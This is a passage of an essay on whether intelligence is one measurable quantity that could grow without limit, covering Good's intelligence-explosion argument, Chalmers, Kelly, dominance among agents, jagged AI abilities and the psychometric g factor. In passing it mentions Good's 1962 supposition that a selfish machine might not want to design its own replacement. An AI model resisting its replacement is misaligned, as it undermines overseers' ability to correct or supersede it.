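# Whether intelligence is a single quantity and whether it can increase without limit

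## The claim that machines could become ever more intelligent, and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines repeatedly design better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965, and forecasts of ever more intelligent AI still rely on his argument. The idea is less remote now because, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, people have already used AI systems to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments that improve them.

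How far such a process could go depends partly on computers and research budgets, and partly on what intelligence is. Good's argument works only if intelligence comes in levels, if there are levels well above the human one, and if a designer can raise a machine from one level to the next by working on it.

### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that he expected "explosive" progress, meaning far faster than any science had ever seen, and he guessed the date would be 1978.

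Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and argued from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it far surpasses people.
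3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same again, and so can each machine after it.
5. The series leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a forecast. Step 2 follows from the definition, and step 3 is sound provided the first machine is not already as intelligent as possible. Step 4 does not follow from the definition, and in the famous passage Good supports it only with the word "unquestionably". A machine could far surpass its designers and still produce a successor only slightly better than itself, and that successor might produce nothing better at all.

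In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers works out what step 4 would require. He uses AI<sub>1</sub> for the first machine that is more intelligent than any human, AI<sub>0</sub> for its creator, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. The series reaches superintelligence if every AI<sub>n</sub> creates an AI<sub>n+1</sub> that exceeds it by at least δ, and if enough steps of size δ add up to a very large difference. The steps would not shrink under a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if each gain led to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems were not much better as designers. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters"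 because a war could interrupt the series, or machines able to build a successor might be disinclined to.

### Agents, environments and self-improvement

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a program or an organisation. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to those actions and supplies that information. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and a scientist's includes the laboratory, the library and all other scientists.

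Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The "self" that improves may be a single agent or a line of agents, each of which designs the next. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement, along with cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains soon stop. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but this is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

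### What "more intelligent" could mean

Good defines the machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity, so he doesn't need to say what intelligence is. Anyone comparing two machines that are each better at different things does need to define it. The proposed definitions fall into three groups.

One family of definitions bases intelligence on success at goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a formal measure of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else therefore scores low.

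Other definitions are based on how efficiently an agent learns. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the system's prior knowledge and the amount of experience it needed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, offers this as one way to quantify intelligence. By this standard, two programs that play chess equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million.

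The oldest kind of definition equates intelligence with what mental tests measure. Alfred Binet's 1905 test had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. A modern IQ score compares a person with a group whose average score is 100. Legg and Hutter accept that such tests measure something important in people, but they want an absolute measure for machines. Their reasons are that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that a comparison group of machines would change with every advance in technology.

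### Three assumptions and who disputes them

Whichever definition one picks, Good's argument in its usual form assumes three things about it:

- Agents fall into a single order. Of any two, one is more intelligent or they are equal.
- There is much room above the human level.
- Intelligence is a property of the agent, so that a designer can raise it by changing the agent, or by building a changed successor, without also having to change the environment.

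Chalmers acknowledges the need for a single order. Unless we can compare intelligence between systems, he writes, the notion of a machine beyond the human level does not make sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the same point with a graph in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Plotting an exponential curve of intelligence against time requires an axis for intelligence, and that axis requires a linear order. They deny that such an order exists because they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh all possible goals and environments against each other. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, by contrast, defends a formal scale. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues only for an informal ordering, visible at large enough milestones, from methods that work in few environments to methods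 that work in many.

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects both the assumption that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale and the assumption that there is room above humans. His 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, lists them as separate mistakes, which is more careful than much of the literature. He asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) likewise finds no good argument for placing humans near the top, though he cannot rule out that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals. These arguments shift the burden of proof onto Kelly, but they don't establish how far above humans the limit is.

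In a 2017 essay, Chollet attacked the idea that intelligence belongs to the agent, like a "brain in jar" that someone could improve regardless of its situation. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that the bottleneck on human intelligence is currently the environment, and that most of that intelligence is in civilisation, not in the brain. Yudkowsky replied that no major technical writer on the subject holds the brain-in-jar view, and that it hardly matters whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it behaves coherently from the outside. Good had made a similar point in 1962, writing that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one or several. Yudkowsky's reply is a fair answer to the brain-in-jar charge, but it leaves open how much of what limits an agent lies outside it, which no definition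 can settle.

### Why the assumptions stand or fall separately

Someone can believe that intelligence falls on a single scale without believing that the scale goes on forever. Hutter gives the example of a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. In that world nobody could dispute what intelligence is, and every player has a place on one scale. The scale has a top because no player can do better than tic-tac-toe's perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is too large to carry out in practice. Chess players could therefore keep getting closer to the top without ever reaching it. Hutter's preferred measure for the real world is similar to chess in this respect. It assigns every agent a number between zero and one, and the highest number belongs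 to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run.

Conversely, machines' abilities could grow without limit even if no single scale measured intelligence. Suppose two machines are scored on proving theorems and on designing bridges, and neither score has a maximum. In year *n*, machine A scores 2*n* on theorems and *n* on bridges, while machine B scores *n* on theorems and 2*n* on bridges. We can't rank A against B overall without deciding how much weight to give each score. Yet all four scores grow without bound, and from the second year on, both machines outscore a person who scores 1 on each task.

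Chalmers gives a general argument of this kind under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". It assumes that there is some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that systems with more of G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have themselves. Then G explodes, if nothing intervenes, and so does any other capacity H, as long as large enough increases in G bring increases in H. Much of Good's conclusion can therefore be kept even if intelligence has no single scale. However, each capacity still needs its own measure, and the link between G and H has to be established separately for each H. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he warns that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in machines.

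Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level of it. He devotes his paper to denying that machine intelligence would then grow as fast and for as long as an intelligence explosion requires.

The idea that intelligence belongs to the agent can also fail on its own. Yudkowsky observes that people in 2017 could solve problems by methods that nobody in 1517 would have recognised as solutions, such as cooling a house with a compressor. He uses this to show how wide a gap in ability can be, but the brain changed little in those five centuries, so the example supports Chollet's view at least as well. Someone could accept that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase a great deal and still think that much of the increase happens outside any one agent.

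### Two senses of "without limit"

In the strict sense, intelligence can increase without limit if, for every level of intelligence, some agent could exceed it. In the loose sense, the phrase means only that agents could get far beyond the human level, whether or not there is a limit higher up. Chalmers's yardstick for "far beyond" is a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Hutter reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level and uses "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. An intelligence singularity requires more than the strict sense does, since intelligence could grow without limit and still be finite at every time.

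A numerical example shows how much these claims differ, assuming a scale on which percentages make sense. If "far beyond" means a hundred times the human level, a figure Chalmers uses as an illustration, and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough. The loose claim would still be true if progress then hit a hard ceiling. If the gains instead shrink as Chalmers imagines when he discusses diminishing returns, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, machines become ever more intelligent, but none is ever as much as 22% above the starting point.

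Kelly argues that reason is probably finite because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are. Even if he is right, this counts only against the strict claim, which few people defend. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity, and he notes that growth might level off only after many orders of magnitude. Chalmers agrees that physics would stop the process somewhere, but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near that point. Kelly also suggests that humans may already be at or close to the maximum. If that were true, Good's argument would fail. Thorstad's objection also applies to the loose claim, because he doubts that growth would last long enough to make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

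Good needed only the loose claim. In 1962 he considered a "ceiling" to machine intelligence and called it "odds on" that there was none. But the ceiling he had in mind was low. Machines at that level would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans.

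## Whether agents with different abilities can be ranked on one scale

Good's argument in its usual form requires that agents can be ranked in a single order. Two agents are easy to rank when one is better at everything. When each is better at something, the ranking depends on how much each ability counts, and critics of the single scale think there is no right way to decide that.

### Dominance

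One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Suppose three agents attempt two tasks, each marked out of 100. The last three columns give their overall scores when the first task carries a quarter, a half and three quarters of the weight.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Weight ¼ | Weight ½ | Weight ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 37.5 | 55 | 72.5 |
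| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 76.25 | 82.5 | 88.75 |

Suppose agent A scores 90 on task 1 and 20 on task 2, B scores 60 on both, and C scores 95 and 70. C dominates A and B because it scores higher on both tasks, but neither A nor B dominates the other. If task 1 has weight *w* and task 2 has weight 1 − *w*, A's overall score is 20 + 70*w* and B's is always 60, so A beats B only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. C's overall score is 70 + 25*w*, which is the highest of the three for every *w* from 0 to 1.

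Dominance also holds when the marking changes. If a more lenient examiner gives A 40 on task 2 and leaves the other marks unchanged, C still dominates both A and B, but A now beats B whenever task 1 carries more than 40% of the weight.

However, dominance gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of agents unranked. More pairs go unranked as the list of tasks grows. Suppose two agents are equally likely to win each task, and winning one task has no bearing on winning another. One agent will dominate in half of all comparisons if there are two tasks, but in only about one in 500,000 if there are twenty. Real abilities tend to correlate, in people and in AI systems, so dominance is much more common than in this example.

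### Kelly's argument and Felten's answer

Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. His argument in The Technium has four steps:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory.
2. No single metric combines them.
3. Different minds are strong in different kinds. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do.
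4. No single machine will do everything people do, and do it better.

In support of step 2, Kelly names eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any ascending order. There is some evidence for an order among primates. Duke Health describes a comparison by Deaner and colleagues that combined many kinds of test. In one, an animal saw several crossing strings, only one of them tied to a treat, and could pull just one. A few species swapped places from one task to another, but overall the great apes did much better than monkeys and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives). Species can therefore be roughly ranked even if the higher-ranked ones don't do better on every task. But primates are close relatives, and the result doesn't show where an octopus would rank.

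In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one agent can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. He compares this to playing centre field in baseball, which takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. This relation, called dominance, gives "smarter than humans" at least one clear meaning, so steps 1 to 3 are not enough for Kelly's conclusion.

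One of Felten's readers objected that we know the component skills of centre fielding but not those of intelligence. This makes it hard to verify that one agent is at least as good as another at every component skill of intelligence, but the claim still has meaning. A more serious limit is that Felten compares a professional with an amateur. Two major-league centre fielders will usually each be better at some skill, so his answer doesn't rank them.

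So Kelly's case depends on step 4. He supports it with an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, from which he infers that a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. But a general-purpose machine could lose to specialised machines and still outperform people. The maxim also applies most clearly when competitors have equal resources, and machines need not be limited to the brain's resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith lists the brain's constraints, including cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory.

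Kelly adds that industrial machines as a class can beat any person's physical feats, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. The distinction between a class and a single machine is less clear for software, because a program that passes arithmetic to a calculator and chess to a chess engine has the abilities of all three and counts as one agent.

### The argument that every weighting is arbitrary

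Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against a single scale. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. To turn that into one number, someone would have to sort all tasks into types, weight the types, score the agent on each and combine the scores. They see no uniquely right way to do this. An agent might score 3.56 on one model and very differently on another that is about as plausible.

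Vision shows how hard the first choices are. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of a measure ignores a large part of human cognition and of AI research, while including it means someone has to decide how much it counts.

The ranking also depends on the rule for combining scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention rules under which serious incompetence at an important task keeps the overall score low, however good the agent is at other tasks. An extreme version scores each agent by its worst task, which puts B (60) above A (20). Scoring by the best task puts A (90) above B (60). C comes first both times, and it can't fall below A or B under any rule in which a better result on one task doesn't reduce the total. The argument therefore refutes a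 complete ranking, but not comparisons in which one agent does at least as well as another on every task and better on some.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that dominance almost never holds across all possible tasks. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail in the deep sea. Any list on which one agent dominates another has to omit some tasks, which gives them a weight of zero. This is correct, and the choice of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy observed that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, the AI of 2020 was arguably already smarter than any human. Legg and Hutter designed their measure to weight all computable environments by a fixed rule instead of by human interests.

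A useful comparison may also not require strict dominance. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a sibling who is better than you at two thousand things while you are better at one. It would be a little silly to insist that the two of you were equally able.

A drawing in John Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) helps make the idea more exact. It shows a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms people in 17 of 20 domains. If every lead is the same size, people come out ahead overall only if their three domains carry more than half the total weight, so each of the three would have to count nearly six times as much as each of the other 17. Some arbitrariness remains because the count depends on how one divides the domains. Someone could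 split musical composition into two thousand genres and reverse the conclusion about the siblings, but they would have to defend the split.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

If no scale is natural, AI systems need not pass through a human-like stage on the way to surpassing people. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they work across many domains and have extreme abilities by human standards, but have significant deficits, such as making up answers. Sotos had used "savant" more broadly, for any computing system far better than people in only one or a few domains, including pocket calculators. Schneider calls an AI "hyperintelligent" if it is either a savant system or a superintelligence. She reserves "strict AGI" for a system whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal human, and doubts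 that anyone will build one, because designers would have to weaken abilities that are already superhuman.

In the example, let B be a person, with scores of (60, 60), and let a machine improve steadily from A's scores to C's. With equal weights, the machine matches the person's overall score near (91, 29). It never resembles the person, and it ends up scoring higher on both tasks. Schneider warns that people who wait for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is near could miss what is happening. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but also deny that there is a definite point at which the machine passes the human level. In the example, that point depends on the weights. If task 1 counts for only a quarter of the total, the machine reaches the person's overall score a little more than halfway along its path.

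Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", unlike the "familiar intelligence" of a typical human. AI is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes both within one domain. An image classifier can recognise objects under a wide range of conditions, yet mislabel a picture because of changes that people can't see. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people don't notice. Optical illusions fool people, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one absurd mistake doesn't prove that an AI system is far below us, nor does a high IQ score prove that it is generally capable.

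This is convincing. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, which is less convincing. A different architecture is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but not to expect some of them to stay below the human level. C's scores, for example, are uneven, but both are higher than B's. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" because people judge an AI system's profile by comparing it with their own.

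### Russell's chimpanzee

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if the smarter agent isn't better at everything. He grants that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But chimpanzees, he says, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would also be meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he makes a similar point by imagining a gorilla that wonders whether its ancestors should have produced humans. He adds that the analogy isn't exact, because gorillas didn't design humans.

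This works as a reply to Kelly because most people are more confident that humans are smarter than chimpanzees than they are of any theory of how to combine abilities. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, notes that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees won none. Something real explains that difference, even if nobody can define it precisely.

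But the reply establishes only one comparison, between two species that are very far apart. It doesn't show how to rank two machines that are close together, or provide the scale needed to plot a curve of rising intelligence. One species' power over another is also imperfect evidence of greater intelligence. A virus can kill people without being smarter than they are, and humans' power over chimpanzees owes a good deal to numbers, tools and inherited knowledge. Kelly could say only that humans have a dangerous combination of abilities, without calling them smarter, and the danger to chimpanzees would be the same.

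Carlsmith's report uses "intelligence" as a label for a "loose cluster of abilities", including planning, learning and cooperating, and says that very little depends on the term. A loose cluster is enough for an argument that AI could be dangerous, but a claim that intelligence will grow by some percentage a year requires a single quantity that can be measured.

### Replacing the scale with one capacity

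The explosion without intelligence that Chalmers describes gives up the scale. It relies instead on a capacity G, such as programming ability, that feeds its own growth, and on a link from G to each other capacity H that people care about. He defines two strengths of link:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, it has at least proportionately more H. Twice the G means at least twice the H.
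- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds it.

The explosion in G requires that G strictly track the ability to create systems with G. H only has to track G loosely, though loose tracking can delay H's growth. If G rises by 10% per generation but H grows a hundredfold only after G has grown a thousandfold, H takes 73 generations to grow a hundredfold, instead of the 49 it would take if it grew in proportion to G.

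Suppose G loosely tracks every capacity on a finite list. Then for each capacity there is a level of G that guarantees better-than-human performance. A system above the highest of those levels outperforms people on every capacity on the list, so it can be ranked above them without deciding how much weight each capacity should get.

The argument's obvious weak point is its assumption that an increase in one ability, G, will bring an increase in another, H. Chalmers lists "correlation obstacles" among the ways an intelligence explosion could fail to matter. Programming ability might increase greatly without a similar increase in skill at science or making peace, which would produce a savant system. He regards the extent of the correlations as an open question, but argues that they need hold only within some type of system that can be built. He also suggests that G need not bring H directly,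 as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a machine that is very bad at recognising faces could still write an excellent face-recognition program. This is plausible for abilities that good software can supply, but less so for those that depend on slow experiments or scarce data.

Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth apply to G as much as to intelligence. Programming ability, like intelligence, also combines several skills. One system may write faster code and another may make fewer errors, so the weighting problem recurs on a smaller scale. It is easier to handle there because the relevant weights are the ones that predict how good the next system will be, and researchers could in principle measure those.

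### How near AI systems are to dominance

If a machine did better than people at every task anyone considered important, it would rank above them whatever the weights. The weights would still affect the size of its lead. C, for example, leads B by 10 points if only task 2 counts and by 35 if only task 1 does. The weights would also matter when comparing two such machines. A fourth agent, D, with scores of (99, 65), dominates B just as C does, but it beats C only if task 1 carries more than 5/9 of the weight. Good's argument involves comparing each machine with its successor, so the problem of ranking returns above the human level.

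Dominance over "humans" can mean that a machine dominates a typical person, or that it matches or beats the best person at each task. Good's definition, which refers to any man "however clever", requires the second, a standard that probably no human has ever met.

In mid-2026, leading general-purpose systems had not reached even the first. According to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, as reported in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, AI models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time. Models have also struggled with ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests designed to be easy for people. One early puzzle requires adding a pixel to each shape to make it square. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that no model reached the 85% target on the first version until December 2024, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6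 Sol, released in July 2026, scored under 10% on the third version.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness in 2024. He contrasted it with human abilities, which he said are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026).

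One confirmed gap, meaning a task that people can do and a model can't, is enough to show that the model doesn't strictly dominate people on any list that includes the task. But it is poor evidence of how many gaps there are, because the designers of tests like ARC-AGI look for such tasks and write a harder version when models catch up. As long as they can find such tasks, there will be a published gap, even if the tasks become rare.

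The gaps also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took a little over half as long per task. The remaining 27.4% may not be a shortfall against people, who might also fail some of the tasks. This progress fits Felten's expectation that machines would overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another. It fits Kelly's step 4 less well, because he expected many narrow artificial minds, whereas OpenAI describes one system that fills in forms, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software.

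Near-dominance may already be a fair description for some lists of desk-based tasks, but a list of separate tasks can hide how much a small weakness matters. An agent that gets each step right 96% of the time will fail a ten-step job about one time in three, if one error ruins the job and errors are independent. VentureBeat reports that AI agents also fail about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks in the 2026 index.

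## The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the weight given to each test matters less when ranking people than it did when ranking agents A and B. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single quantity, the general factor or *g*. The pattern is the best evidence that human intelligence is one quantity, but psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about how to interpret it.

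### Correlation and Spearman's discovery

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when one score rises in exact proportion to the other, 0 when there is no such tendency, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose four pupils' Latin marks are 2 below average, 1 below, 1 above and 2 above, and their mathematics marks, in the same order, are 1 below, 2 below, 2 above and 1 above. Multiplying each pupil's two deviations from average and adding the results gives 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each subject, so the correlation is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, which is 0.8.

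In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school marks with their musical talent and their ability to distinguish pitches, weights and shades. At one preparatory school, every pair of these measures in his main table correlated positively. Even classics and music correlated at 0.63. He had only thirty-three boys, but Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, note that hundreds of later studies also found only positive correlations among mental tests. They think this pattern, known as the positive manifold, may be the most replicated result in psychology.

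Spearman also saw that inaccurate measurement makes correlations look smaller than they are. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements agree. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's attempts correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is right, since they had aimed at the same bands. Such corrections are useful but can overshoot. When Spearman applied his to intelligence and sensory discrimination, he got 1.01 at one school and 1.04 at another, although no true correlation can exceed 1.

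### Extracting one factor

Four of the subjects in Spearman's table are enough to show how a factor is extracted. The last column is calculated from his correlations.

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – | 0.67 |

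Suppose each mark depends partly on one common factor and partly on something specific to the subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If the common factor is all that the subjects share, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and mathematics the product is 0.94 × 0.76, or about 0.71, and Spearman observed 0.70. All six products are within 0.015 of the observed correlations. Four loadings can't reproduce every possible set of six correlations, so this close fit is informative.

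Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in its marks that the factor accounts for. This share is 88% for classics and 45% for music, and the average over the four subjects is about two-thirds. The average is lower for broader sets of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

The variation in scores that *g* does not explain comes partly from measurement error and partly from narrower abilities. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and *g* at the top.

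*g* would be a poor candidate for a single scale if it depended heavily on which tests a psychologist chose. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery, and these correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries. These are correlations between estimated factors, with measurement error removed, so people's actual scores would agree less well. The 2004 study also left out some of the batteries' original tests, including those for originality, drawing and social perception, so it shows that conventional test batteries share a factor but not that every valuable mental ability belongs to it.

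The positive manifold also weakens the objection that every weighting is arbitrary. Suppose twenty tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. One examiner gives double weight to the first ten tests, and another gives double weight to the last ten. The two sets of overall scores will correlate at 0.99, compared with 0.80 if the tests were uncorrelated. Two people with similar totals may still swap places, but most pairs will keep the same order. This defence works only for groups in which abilities correlate, and abilities need not correlate across all possible agents.

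### A summary or a cause

Factor analysis can extract a general factor from any table in which all the correlations are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity, so the positive manifold is what needs explaining. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), distinguish *g* as a statistical summary, which is well established, from *g* as a psychological or biological cause, which is not. Spearman himself left some room for doubt, attributing the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

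The simplest explanation is that everyone has some amount of one thing that all mental tasks draw on. Spearman later called it mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed, efficient nerve transmission or brain size. If one of these were the cause, the single scale would have a physical basis. So far each candidate explains only part of *g*. Kovacs and Conway report that the integrity of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, accounts for about 10% of the variance in *g*. Performance on simple tasks such as reacting to a light correlates with IQ at less than 0.30. Working-memory tasks, in which people hold information in mind while using it, correlate with it as high as 0.80, but they involve several processes.

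### Thomson's model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor doesn't require a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes, which he later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In this model, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

A version with eight processes is small enough to check by hand. Each person is good or bad at each process independently, as if decided by eight separate coin tosses. A person's score on a test is the number of the test's processes that they are good at.

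| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| D | 2, 3, 4, 8 |

Each test uses four processes and shares exactly two of them with each of the other tests, so every correlation is 2/4, or 0.5. One factor with a loading of √0.5 (about 0.71) on each test reproduces all six correlations exactly, because the product of any two loadings is 0.5. This factor accounts for half of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real data. Yet the model contains no general ability, and no process is used in all four tests.

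In Thomson's full model, each test uses a random sample of processes. If one test uses a proportion *p*<sub>1</sub> of all the processes and another uses *p*<sub>2</sub>, their expected correlation is the square root of *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub>. The model can also explain much of the agreement between batteries. If two batteries each had fourteen tests, and each test used a random half of a large pool of processes, the batteries' total scores would correlate at about 0.93. The result of Johnson and colleagues therefore doesn't show that *g* has one cause, though it does count against the idea that *g* is an accident of test choice.

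Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory still includes general ability under another name. If any bond can help with any test, then each bond is part of general ability, and the proportion of bonds a test uses plays the same role as its loading on *g*. This criticism is fair for the random version but weaker against the eight-process example, in which each process helps with at most three of the four tests, though a process that helps with three is still fairly general.

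Other objections concern the evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of *g*, had raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should use few processes.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly.
- Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas overlapping samples should make the effects general.

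Kovacs and Conway use similar evidence from brain damage against the idea of a single general ability. Damage in one place can impair verbal skills and spare spatial ones, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. A defender of *g* can answer that the damage affected only the specific abilities. Test scores alone can't settle whether *g* or Thomson's model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison by David Bartholomew and colleagues, found the two statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different things about the brain.

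Thomson's argument works best as a counterexample. *g, a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi saying that his own version, which has thousands of independent abilities, is not meant as a serious account of thought. According to the post, the argument would be more compelling if it came with a believable theory that fits the data and contains nothing resembling *g*.

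### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a theory that tries to explain the general factor without a single underlying cause. They compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish tend to be plentiful in the same lakes, a biologist need not look for a hidden "lake factor", because each may help sustain the others. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently.

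In their model, an ability *x*<sub>i</sub> grows at the rate

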